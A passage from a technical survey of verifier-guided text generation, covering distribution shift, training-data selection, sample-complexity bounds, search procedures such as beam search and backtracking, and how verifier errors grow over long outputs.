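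Two older process verifiers with 7 billion parameters reached only 40.2% and 41.6% in the same search. Wang and colleagues suspect that these verifiers scored such long chains of thought poorly. The weaker of the two, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained to judge whether each step is correct, so using a target that doesn't depend on the generator was not enough. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to compare finished solutions from the new dataset, reached a slightly higher 42.3%. Training on text similar to what the verifier has to score may therefore matter more than the verifier's size or the detail of its labels.

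Wang and colleagues also used their verifier to guide larger generators without retraining it:

| Generator | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The verifier worked about as well for the 7-billion-parameter generator as for the one that supplied its labels. With the largest generator, most of the gain disappeared, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to unfamiliar text and recommend new training data for more capable generators. The smaller budget may also have contributed. The search uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it can still work when every score is too low. Stepwise guided sampling uses the scores as weights,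 so it is probably more sensitive to a change of generator.

### Prefixes that guidance makes common

Guidance changes which prefixes the verifier scores, even with familiar prompts and the original generator. A prefix that was too rare to affect training may become common under guidance. The prefix's value stays the same, because it is defined by how the unguided generator would finish the prefix.

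The sampling identity shows how large this effect can be. Under the target distribution, a prefix is $V(x_{\le i})/Z$ times as common as under the generator, where $Z$ is the generator's average reward. Let $e(x_{\le i})$ be the verifier's squared error on a prefix. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average error on guided prefixes of a given length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[e(x_{\le i})]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{V(x_{\le i})}{Z}\,e(x_{\le i})\right]\le\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[e(x_{\le i})].$$

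Suppose the generator succeeds 1% of the time and the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary prefixes is 0.0004, a typical error of 0.02. On guided prefixes, the mean squared error could be up to 100 times as large, a typical error of 0.2. Validation on the generator's ordinary outputs would not reveal this. If a search always keeps the highest-scoring prefix, the error can exceed this bound, because the search favours prefixes that the verifier overrates.

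*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a generator that revises rejected steps until the verifier accepts the solution. The verifier's feedback changes the distribution of solutions, so its accuracy on the original distribution no longer guarantees that the accepted solution is correct.

### Collecting data from the guided generator

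An obvious remedy is to train the verifier on guided outputs as well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, do this in rounds. They first have the generator write four outputs per prompt without guidance. A reward model scores the finished outputs, and the verifier learns to predict each output's score from every prefix of it. They then use the verifier to guide the generator, score the new outputs with the reward model, and train the verifier on them in the same way.

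On a dialogue task, the average reward with beam search was 2.82 after one round of training, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. The second round helped much less in summarisation, where the reward rose from 4.25 to 4.3. The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the results, so the verifier may partly have learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. GPT-4 judged the guided dialogues better than unguided ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE, but this does not isolate the effect of the second round. Liu and colleagues estimate that their training takes eight times as much computation as FUDGE's, which matches four outputs per prompt in each of two rounds.

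Repeated collection also makes the labels describe how well the *guided* generator finishes a prefix, so they no longer estimate the value that the sampling identity requires. In the two-bit task that requires at least one 0, a first 1 has value 1/2. Under perfect guidance a 0 always follows it, so every guided output that begins with 1 gets the label 1. A verifier trained to match these labels would give both first bits a score of 1. If it still rejected 11, the program would produce 10 half the time instead of a third, as filtering by completability does.

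This change in meaning may not matter to someone who needs only one good output, and the guided success rate may even be the more useful prediction. To preserve the original meaning, a developer can cut guided outputs short and have the unguided generator write new endings, much as Wang and colleagues did with beginnings from larger models. The training set then includes the prefixes that guidance makes common, and its labels still estimate their values. This method requires an extra set of completions.

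Liu and colleagues' verifier transferred well between generators. They trained it on instruction-following outputs from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When it guided Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the average reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points respectively. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found fading gains in mathematics. A likely reason is that what makes an answer helpful is similar for all three Llama models, while the chance of finishing a proof or calculation correctly depends heavily on the model's ability.

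In one experiment on resisting harmful requests, a verifier even worked better when trained on another generator's outputs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered safely 92.9% of the time without guidance, 96.1% with a verifier trained on its own outputs, and 97.5% with one trained on the outputs of an "uncensored" version. The difference between the two verifiers is small for a test of 200 prompts. But a generator that is nearly always safe produces few bad examples, so a verifier may learn more from a model that fails more often.

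### Which examples carry the most information

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much training data a process verifier needs for problems that combine images and text. Their full dataset contains 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million steps. A step counts as good if at least one of its 16 rollouts succeeds. Only 3.6% of the steps count as bad, and fewer than 8% of the solutions contain both good and bad steps.

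They ranked the solutions by how informative they should be, using only the existing labels. Let $p$ be the share of good steps in a solution and $R$ the average success rate of the rollouts from those steps. If no step is good, $R$ is set to 1. The ranking score is

$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,R.$$

A solution in which 60% of the steps are good, with an average success rate of 0.7, scores 0.20. If all the steps are good and the success rate is 0.9, the score is only 0.045, because the solution has no bad steps to contrast with the good ones. A mixed solution also scores low if rollouts from its good steps rarely succeed, since the "good" labels may rest on one or two lucky rollouts.

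The table compares random and selected subsets for two pretrained models. The numbers are F1 scores (out of 100) for judging steps against human labels.

| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Random 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Selected 5% | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |
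| All | 65.1 | 65.6 |

With InternVL, training on a random 5% of the data brought most of the improvement, and training on a selected 10% matched the full dataset. Qwen needed a selected 25%. Both parts of the ranking score contributed. With InternVL and 25% of the data, choosing mixed solutions alone gave 64.7, and choosing reliable ones alone gave 62.8, worse than a random choice. Li and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit training more than a shortage of examples does.

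The selection reduces training time but not labelling, because it needs the results of all 16 rollouts for every step. It also suits verifiers of step correctness better than verifiers of value. In the 25% subset that favoured mixed solutions, the share of bad steps rose from 3.6% to 11%. A verifier of value trained on such a subset would probably underestimate the generator's success rate, because the selection depends on the outcomes the verifier has to predict. Selecting by features of the prefix alone would avoid this bias.

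### Sample bounds for verifiers of step correctness

Balcan and colleagues prove how many examples are enough to learn a verifier of step correctness under idealised conditions. They assume a finite set $H$ of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner sees $m$ random solutions, each with its first faulty step marked, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of solutions survives this test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Since there are at most $|H|$ such candidates, the probability that any of them survives is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

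$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With a million candidates, about 1,700 solutions are enough for an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace $\ln|H|$ with a term proportional to $d\log T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are, and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. Because the term grows only with the logarithm of $T$, longer solutions add little to the number needed. The formula is of no practical use for large networks. If every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, it requires about 8 trillion solutions, whereas real verifiers learn from a few million or fewer.

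This guarantee covers only solutions from the same distribution as the training set, so it no longer holds once the generator's outputs change in response to the verifier. Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stronger goal, where the verifier must reject every faulty solution on most problems, whatever process produced it. This requires stronger assumptions about the data.

Suppose each training problem has only a few correct solutions and a reference solver supplies them all. The learner can then label every prefix of these solutions as correct and every one-step departure from them as faulty. The same formula applies, with $m$ now counting problems, so 1,700 problems are again enough in the example. But if every token is a step and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a single 100-token solution has about 5 million departures to label. The learner will also label a valid solution as faulty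 if the solver omits it.

The learner needs far more training problems if the solver supplies only one random correct solution per problem. It then accepts a new solution only if every candidate verifier consistent with the data accepts it. One of these candidates is the perfect verifier, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution, but it may reject correct ones. With a million candidates, the bound is about 700 million problems for the learner to accept at least 90% of the correct solutions on 99% of problems. Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of training problems must in general grow in proportion to the number of candidates, $|H|$, although some sets of candidates with a special structure need far fewer.

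### When labels on finished outputs are enough

A label on a finished output does not show which step was responsible, so it seems much less informative than labels on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the disadvantage can be modest. In their setting, the final reward is the sum of hidden rewards for $H$ steps (here $H$ is a number, not a set of verifiers). The learner sees only the sum. From a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the true step rewards, it picks the reward function whose sums fit the data best. It then uses this function to estimate the average reward of some other way of generating outputs, $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

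$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled outputs. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches any combination of a state and an action more often than the process that produced the data.

The proof is difficult because errors on different steps could cancel in the sum and go unnoticed. Jia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the process reached it. If many histories lead to the same state, each can be followed by any continuation from that state, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. This argument introduces a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Under the formula, ten times as many steps can require a thousand times as many outputs for the same accuracy.

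Language models that write token by token do not benefit from this argument, because their state is the entire prefix, so two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage ratio for steps then essentially becomes the ratio for whole outputs. With a reward of 0 or 1, that ratio is only 5 for a generator that succeeds one time in five, but about a million for the string of twenty zeros. Labels on finished outputs can therefore be enough when the generator already succeeds fairly often, but they carry little information when it almost never succeeds.

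If developers can also sample completions from any prefix, they can turn final labels into scores for individual steps. Jia and colleagues prove that progress, the change in value from one step to the next, is a valid reward for training a generator, whichever model writes the completions. For text, this is because the progress scores along a solution add up to its final reward minus the value of the empty prefix, which is the same for every solution to a given problem. Values themselves do not cancel when summed, and Jia and colleagues prove that using them as step rewards can lead to a worse generator.

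## How the scores steer generation

A verifier only supplies scores. A separate program uses them to steer generation, and different programs can produce very different texts from the same scores. Suppose a generator must add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The table lists three steps it might write next, with invented probabilities and scores. The last column gives the verifier's score after the generator has also written the most likely step that follows.

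| Possible next step | Generator's probability | Verifier's score | Score one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers one at a time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Use the formula n(n − 1)/2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The formula is wrong because it gives the sum up to 99. The verifier scores it too high at first, and the score falls only when the next step gives 4,950.

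### Sampling in proportion to the scores

Stepwise guided sampling multiplies each candidate's probability by its score, rescales the products to sum to one, and draws the next step from the result. Here the products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.08, so the program adds the numbers one at a time in 34% of cases, pairs them in 43% and uses the false formula in 23%. It never returns to an earlier step. With exact values, this procedure samples from the target distribution, so it suits tasks where the generator's own probabilities still matter, such as the formal translations that Yang and Klein produced with FUDGE.

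If the candidates are single tokens and the verifier is small, the program can score all of them. If they are sentences, there are far too many to score, but the generator can propose one at a time until the program accepts one, with the probability of acceptance equal to the proposal's score. The chance of proposing and accepting a sentence is its probability times its score, so the resulting distribution is the same as if the program had scored every candidate. In the example, a proposal is accepted with probability 0.35, so one step takes 2.9 proposals on average.

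This is wasteful when all the scores are low. If the generator has a 1% chance of success whatever it writes next, the program will reject 99 of every 100 proposals for no benefit. Dividing by an upper bound solves the problem. With exact values, the program can accept a step with probability

$$\frac{1}{C_{\text{step}}}\cdot\frac{V(x_{\le i})}{V(x_{<i})}.$$

This acceptance probability never exceeds 1, because the coverage ratio per step is the largest possible ratio of the two values. The generator's proposals have an average value of $V(x_{<i})$, so the program accepts a fraction $1/C_{\text{step}}$ of them and needs $C_{\text{step}}$ proposals per step on average. The program needs a rough estimate of the coverage ratio in advance. If the estimate is too low, the program will choose the highest-value steps less often than it should.

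A simpler rule is to accept every proposal whose score passes a threshold. Botta and colleagues analyse this rule for proposals of a single token and a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the program in the example never adds the numbers one at a time. It pairs them in 75% of cases and uses the formula in 25%, after 2.5 proposals on average. The rule treats scores of 0.5 and 0.8 the same, so the accepted steps keep the generator's proportions. It suits hard constraints such as a required format, where a prefix is either acceptable or not. It needs a limit on the number of proposals, since the program would otherwise get stuck at a prefix from which no proposal passes.

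### Keeping the highest score

Many programs keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of sampling by score. In blockwise best-of-K, the generator writes K versions of the next block of tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and the generator continues from there. With four samples, the program in the example chooses the false formula 34% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one sample contains it. With 100 samples, it would almost always choose the false formula.

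The generator writes K tokens for every token the program keeps, just as in best-of-N with N = K. But the blockwise method is attractive for chat because the program can show the user each block right after choosing it, while best-of-N must finish every output first.

Beam search lets continuations of different prefixes compete. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use a version with two settings, the number of candidates N and the number of continuations per prefix M:

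1. The generator writes N versions of the first step.
2. The verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M.
3. The generator writes M continuations of each remaining prefix, which makes N candidates again.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are finished, and then chooses among their answers.

With N = 16 and M = 4, for instance, four prefixes survive each round, and the search generates about as many tokens as 16 complete solutions contain. This kind of search is common in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps. In the example, a search that keeps two prefixes will keep the formula and the pairs. One step later their scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so the pairs rank higher. A search that keeps only one prefix would already have discarded the pairs.

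Lookahead search tries to find such mistakes before choosing a candidate. The generator continues each candidate for up to k more steps, always taking its most likely token, and the candidate receives the score at the end of this continuation. With a lookahead of one step, the program in the example chooses the pairs immediately. Because the generator writes up to k + 1 steps for each candidate, Snell and colleagues count the compute used as N(k + 1) solutions.

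Monte Carlo tree search also keeps the prefixes that it is not currently extending. It repeatedly picks a branch, favoring both high average scores and branches it has rarely visited, then extends it and updates the averages of all the prefixes leading to it. After the formula's score falls to 0.3, the search can return to the pairs. Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps to learn values, which a trained verifier has already learned.

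| Procedure | One at a time | Pairs | False formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stepwise guided sampling | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Accepting scores above 0.4 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Best of four samples | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| Best of all three candidates | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Beam search keeping two prefixes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Looking one step ahead | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The ranking depends on these numbers. If the verifier had scored the third step correctly, taking the highest score immediately would have been best.

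### One good output or the target distribution

Sampling and maximising have different aims, so a procedure can be good at one and bad at the other. Beam search is not designed to preserve the relative probabilities the generator assigns to its outputs, but one might expect it to be at least as good as sampling at finding a single correct proof.

Rohatgi and colleagues give a counterexample in which the search does worse even with exact values. Suppose the generator writes strings of 20 digits by flipping a fair coin for each digit. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512, whatever follows. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The generator produces that ending on average once in 1,024 attempts, so a first 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half the value of a first 1.

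The next nine digits do not affect either value, so beam search favors prefixes that start with 1. Unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes, it has dropped every prefix that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, and it ends with a reward of 1/512. Stepwise guided sampling picks a first 0 one time in three. When it does, it always gets the full reward, because any later digit that would lose that reward has a value of zero. Its average reward is about 0.33, and someone who only wants the best output can run it a few times and keep the best result.

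This failure occurs only when rewards are graded. If every output is either right or wrong and the values are exact, choosing the token with the highest value at each step always produces a correct output. The best token's value is at least the average over all tokens, which is the value of the current prefix. The value therefore never falls as tokens are added, and the last value is the reward itself. For tasks such as mathematics, the danger in maximising comes mainly from errors in the scores.

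Beam search would also succeed in the counterexample if it scored each prefix by the highest final reward that any completion can reach. For rewards of 0 or 1, this score is completability. Developers can estimate an average reward by sampling rollouts, but the samples may miss the one completion in a million that determines the maximum. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search with ordinary values beats sampling in some other cases, so neither method is always better at finding high rewards.

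With imperfect scores, sampling has a further advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, point out that a pure search for reward can settle on unnatural text that happens to score well. Their own method keeps the generator's probabilities in the target. It starts from a finished response, cuts it at a random place, and has the frozen generator rewrite everything after the cut. If the scores of the old and new responses are $S$ and $S'$, the program accepts the new one with probability

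$$\min\!\big(1,\;e^{(S'-S)/\beta}\big).$$

The generator's probabilities do not appear, because the generator already favoured likely text when it wrote the new ending. After enough rounds, the responses follow the distribution with a penalty for departing from the generator's distribution. This holds only if the cut is equally likely in both responses, which can fail here because the possible cuts depend on the response's length. The method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, from 8.8 to 44.5. It scores only finished responses, so it needs no process verifier, but each round requires a complete new ending.

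### Backtracking with a quota and a stride

A program that only moves forward cannot repair a mistake that it notices late. Botta and colleagues let it go back a fixed distance. Their algorithm takes a prompt, the generator, the verifier, a maximum length, a quota Q for how often the program may go back, and a stride B for how many tokens it erases each time:

1. The generator samples the next token.
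2. If the verifier rejects the new prefix and some quota remains, the program erases the last B tokens and reduces the quota by one.
3. The generator writes B tokens in their place, taking its most likely token at each position. The verifier does not check these tokens individually.
4. The program returns to step 1 until the output ends or reaches the maximum length.

Once the quota runs out, the generator samples without guidance. The procedure adds at most Q · B generator calls. It keeps only one output in memory and suits text in which a local error can ruin everything after it, such as code.

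The greedy rewriting in step 3 is meant to return the generator to familiar text. Botta and colleagues had found that their bracket-writing generator made many more mistakes after unusual beginnings. An unlikely token makes the prefix more unusual, so the method replaces erased tokens with those the generator assigns the highest probability.

Going back and regenerating works when the mistake came from an unlucky draw, but not when the mistake is the generator's most likely output. In the example with the sum, a program with a stride of one step would reject the step of adding the numbers one at a time, then write it again because it is the most likely step. Going back further helps only if the greedy text differs from the rejected text at some earlier point.

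In the bracket experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how many symbols the program erased. Botta and colleagues had the generator complete prefixes that ended just before an error. It succeeded on 33.1% with truncated sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, and on 33.4% with greedy decoding. When they forced one erasure before resuming truncated sampling, accuracy rose to 36.6% with one symbol erased, 59.1% with four and 79.0% with eight. Many errors therefore depended on something several symbols back.

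With the trained verifier deciding when to go back, both the quota and the stride helped:

| Quota | Stride 2 | Stride 4 | Stride 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.762 | 0.921 |

The rise from 0.331 to 0.921 applies only to prefixes chosen because the generator had failed there. Even in the best setting, about half of the rejections were unnecessary, because the generator could have completed those prefixes correctly without going back.

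Botta and colleagues then drew 10,000 new prompts with the same unusual mix of brackets. With quota 4 and stride 4, backtracking cut the number of errors from 240 to 179 under truncated sampling, and from 462 to 200 when the generator sampled from its full distribution. The standard errors are between 1 and 8, so both improvements are clear. Variety hardly changed, with an average of 5.5 different completions out of ten for the same prompt with backtracking and 5.8 without it.

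Greedy rewriting was essential in this test. When the program erased the tokens but resumed ordinary truncated sampling, it made 246 errors, no fewer than without a verifier. In all 225 remaining mistakes that Botta and colleagues examined, the program had used up its quota, and they suggest a larger one. But in the 23 mistakes they list in detail, the wrong symbol was always the generator's most likely choice, often with a probability above 0.9. More attempts may not help much in such cases unless the program also goes back further.

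The experiment on Python tests compared backtracking with blockwise best-of-N, where each block was one line of code. The table counts every token CodeLlama generated, including rejected ones.

| Method | Distinct correct tests | Standard error | Generator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, quota 4 and stride 4 | 0.714 | 0.011 | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 blocks | 0.684 | 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 | 38,231 |
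| Best of 4 blocks | 0.623 | 0.036 | 65,496 |
| Best of 8 blocks | 0.559 | 0.038 | 122,933 |

At equal compute, backtracking's lead over the best of two blocks is smaller than its standard error of about 0.040. It clearly beats the best of eight, with less than a third of the calls. The call count even favours the blockwise method, which stopped after eight tests while the others went on to write irrelevant text. More candidates probably hurt because always taking the highest-scoring one tends to produce similar lines, and the measure counts only distinct tests. Errors in the block verifier may also have contributed.

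Backtracking looks better on misleading prompts. When the function that appends an item had a name such as `add` or `exp`, ordinary sampling fell to 0.606, while backtracking stayed at 0.710. Greedy rewriting was important in the bracket task but made almost no difference with CodeLlama (0.714 with it, 0.711 without).

### Controlled Decoding and the first budget comparisons

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, combined token-by-token guidance and best-of-K in one framework. Their verifier and generator were both small versions of Google's PaLM 2. They trained one verifier by using each output's final reward as the target for its prefixes, as FUDGE does. They trained another to make its scores consistent from one token to the next, by setting each prefix's target to the average of the verifier's own scores for the possible next tokens, weighted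 by the generator's probabilities.

One way to guide generation at every token is to multiply the generator's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the average reward over possible completions and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This rule is provably optimal when the penalty for departing from the generator's distribution applies to one token at a time. Sampling whole outputs from the target distribution instead requires the average of $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward of a completed output. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 1 in a tenth of its completions and 0 in the rest, while another always leads to a reward of 0.1. With $\lambda=5$, the first rule gives both prefixes a weight of 1.6, but sampling from the target distribution requires a weight of 15.7 for the first prefix.

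Blockwise selection worked better than this in their experiments. In a test that rewarded long responses, choosing among 6 candidates per block gave about the same length as choosing the best of 50 complete responses, with a similar shift away from the generator. A bound on that shift helps to explain why. Taking the best of K samples changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most

$$\log K-\frac{K-1}{K},$$

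and the blockwise method incurs up to this amount for every block. For K = 50 the bound is 2.9, and for K = 6 it is 0.96, so three blocks with 6 candidates can shift the text as far as one choice among 50.

Length is an unusually easy reward to predict. For helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection clearly improved the responses but fell short of best-of-K, as it did for summaries. Guidance at every token improved helpfulness only a little, probably because the verifiers were too weak for that task. On finished responses, they matched human preferences only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their labels. Larger blocks gave a better balance between quality and the shift from the generator, at least up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

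Snell and colleagues compared search methods at equal budgets in 2024. They generated solutions with a version of PaLM 2 that they only prompted with examples, and scored them with a verifier that had learned from rollouts to predict success. On 500 competition problems, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for a given budget, although it should have had the most accurate scores.

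The search had probably found flaws in the verifier. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others had only one or two steps. On tasks with a right answer, an exact verifier would not reward either kind of solution.

The effect also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the generator solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress. They suggest that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search only amplifies misleading features the verifier has learned. On harder problems, the generator is much less likely to write a correct solution by itself, and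 the search can guide it towards one.

Choosing the method and its settings according to each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, so a developer saves computation only if they can predict which problems are hard using far less computation than that.

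### What equal computation means

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* repeated this kind of comparison in 2025 with more generators and verifiers. The study tested best-of-N, beam search and a variant that runs several separate searches to keep the solutions diverse. The best method again depended on difficulty, but also strongly on the generator and the process verifier, so a developer can't simply adopt the method that worked best in someone else's experiment. With the best choice for each case, a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on a standard set of mathematics problems.

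Some recent results favour guiding the text as it is written. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) rewards each response by the lowest of several scores, so a gain in one quality cannot offset a loss in another. Choosing among 4 candidates for every 16 tokens gave a higher reward than choosing among 16 complete responses of 256 tokens, and required generating a quarter as much text. But making 16 successive choices can move the text much further from the generator's usual output. The bound from Mudgal and colleagues limits this shift to 10.2 for the blockwise method and 1.8 for best-of-16, so a higher reward alone does not show that the responses are better.

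Gains on reasoning problems have been modest. The guided search by Wang, Zhou and colleagues scored at most 2.5 points higher than choosing among complete solutions on a similar or larger budget, as did the adaptive search with BetaPRM, the verifier that also estimates its own reliability.

Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter model and no verifier. The long chain needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the vote was up to 1.6 times faster because the hardware could generate the shorter chains in parallel.

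The same trade-off applies to guided generation. Backtracking needs few extra tokens but must generate them sequentially, while the blockwise method can generate a block's candidates in parallel. Botta and colleagues defend counting tokens by arguing that a busy service has no idle hardware for the parallel copies. For a single user with a dedicated machine, the blockwise method may well be faster even when it generates several times as much text.

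## How small scoring errors grow over a long output

A guiding program uses the verifier's scores at every step, so a 1,000-step output depends on 1,000 imperfect estimates. Errors in these estimates can let a mistake through, which makes the output wrong. They can also leave every output correct but make some more common, and others rarer, than they are in the target distribution. This second problem matters in tasks such as formal translation, but not to someone who needs a single working program.

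### Mistakes that slip through

Suppose a generator makes a mistake at 1% of steps, and one mistake ruins the output. The verifier catches 90% of the mistakes and never rejects a correct step. Whenever it rejects a step, the program draws a new one. Of every 1,000 proposals, 990 are correct and pass, nine are wrong and fail, and one is wrong and passes. The share of wrong steps among those that the program keeps is therefore 1/991, or about 0.1%. If all steps are independent, the probability that a 1,000-step output has no mistake is

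$$\left(\frac{990}{991}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.36.$$

Without the verifier, the chance that a 1,000-step output is correct is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The verifier improves this greatly, but almost two thirds of the guided outputs are still wrong. At 10,000 steps, the guided success rate also falls to about 0.004%, so this verifier only extends the feasible output length about tenfold. To get 90% of the 1,000-step outputs right, it would have to catch about 99% of the mistakes.

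False rejections do much less harm here than false acceptances, because the program draws another step. If the verifier also rejected a random tenth of the correct steps, the success rate would fall only from 36% to 33%.

The independence assumption is strong because it requires every step to be equally risky and the verifier to be equally likely to catch every mistake. Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 steps are hard and the generator gets each of them wrong half the time, while the other 980 are safe. The average error rate is still 1%, but after filtering, one in eleven of the hard steps is wrong, and only 15% of the outputs are free of mistakes. The bracket task of Botta and colleagues had such hard steps. Dependence can also help, because if the mistakes cluster in a few outputs, more of the others will be entirely correct.

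### Correct outputs in the wrong proportions

Rohatgi and colleagues isolate the second kind of damage with an example in which no output is wrong. A generator writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with probability 1/3. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. Under the target distribution, each letter is therefore a or b with equal probability. The true value of a prefix without a c is (2/3)^n, where n is the number of letters still to come.

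The verifier gives every prefix its true value, except that the score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an *a*. The program never writes a *c*, because any prefix with a *c* scores zero. But it chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

This bias is hard to notice in a short string but becomes obvious as the string gets longer. The table gives the average number of a's (± one standard deviation) and the total variation distance between guided outputs and the target.

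| Length | Number of a's, target | Number of a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 ± 5 | 52.4 ± 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 ± 16 | 524 ± 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 ± 50 | 5,238 ± 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the length. Measured in standard deviations, the surplus therefore also grows with the square root of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a relative error ε and a length n, the distance is at least a constant times ε√n, until it approaches its maximum of 1. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% only delays the damage, and the distance still reaches 0.55 at about 92,000 letters.

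A distance of 0.55 is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, not the share of strings that are bad. At length 1,000, for example, 23% of strings have at least 512 a's under the target, compared with 78% under guidance. Whether this matters depends on what the letters stand for, and a reader may not care if a and b are two equally good phrasings.

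The effect on individual outputs becomes severe as they get longer. At 1,000 letters, the program writes a string with equal numbers of a's and b's about a third as often as it should. At 10,000 letters, it writes one about 85,000 times less often than it should. Strings with no more a's than b's make up half of the target distribution, but at this length the program almost never writes them.

Errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose the verifier overrates a at odd positions and b at even ones. The guided strings then contain the right number of a's on average, so counting letters over the whole string would not reveal the problem. But the total variation distance is the same as if the verifier overrated a at every position, because swapping the names of the letters at even positions turns one case into the other.

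For the general case, assume that every score is within a factor κ of the true value, in either direction. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the output of stepwise guided sampling is then within a total variation distance of

$$n\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}$$

from the target. The argument first bounds the KL divergence between the guided and the ideal choice at each step by 2 ln κ. Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation distance is at most the square root of the KL divergence, then gives the square root, and adding up the steps gives the factor n.

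This bound is very loose. For errors of 10% it already exceeds 1, and so says nothing, at the third token. The same assumption supports a much tighter one. The guided and ideal probabilities of a token differ by at most a factor κ², which limits the KL divergence per step to 2(ln κ)². These divergences add up to at most 2n(ln κ)² for the whole output. Using the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, with half the divergence under the root, only once at the end gives a distance of at most

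$$\sqrt{n}\,\ln\kappa.$$

For errors of 1% and an output of 1,000 tokens, the first bound is 141 and the second is 0.31. Both the second bound and the distance in the letters example grow as √n, so a general bound for small errors cannot grow more slowly than that.

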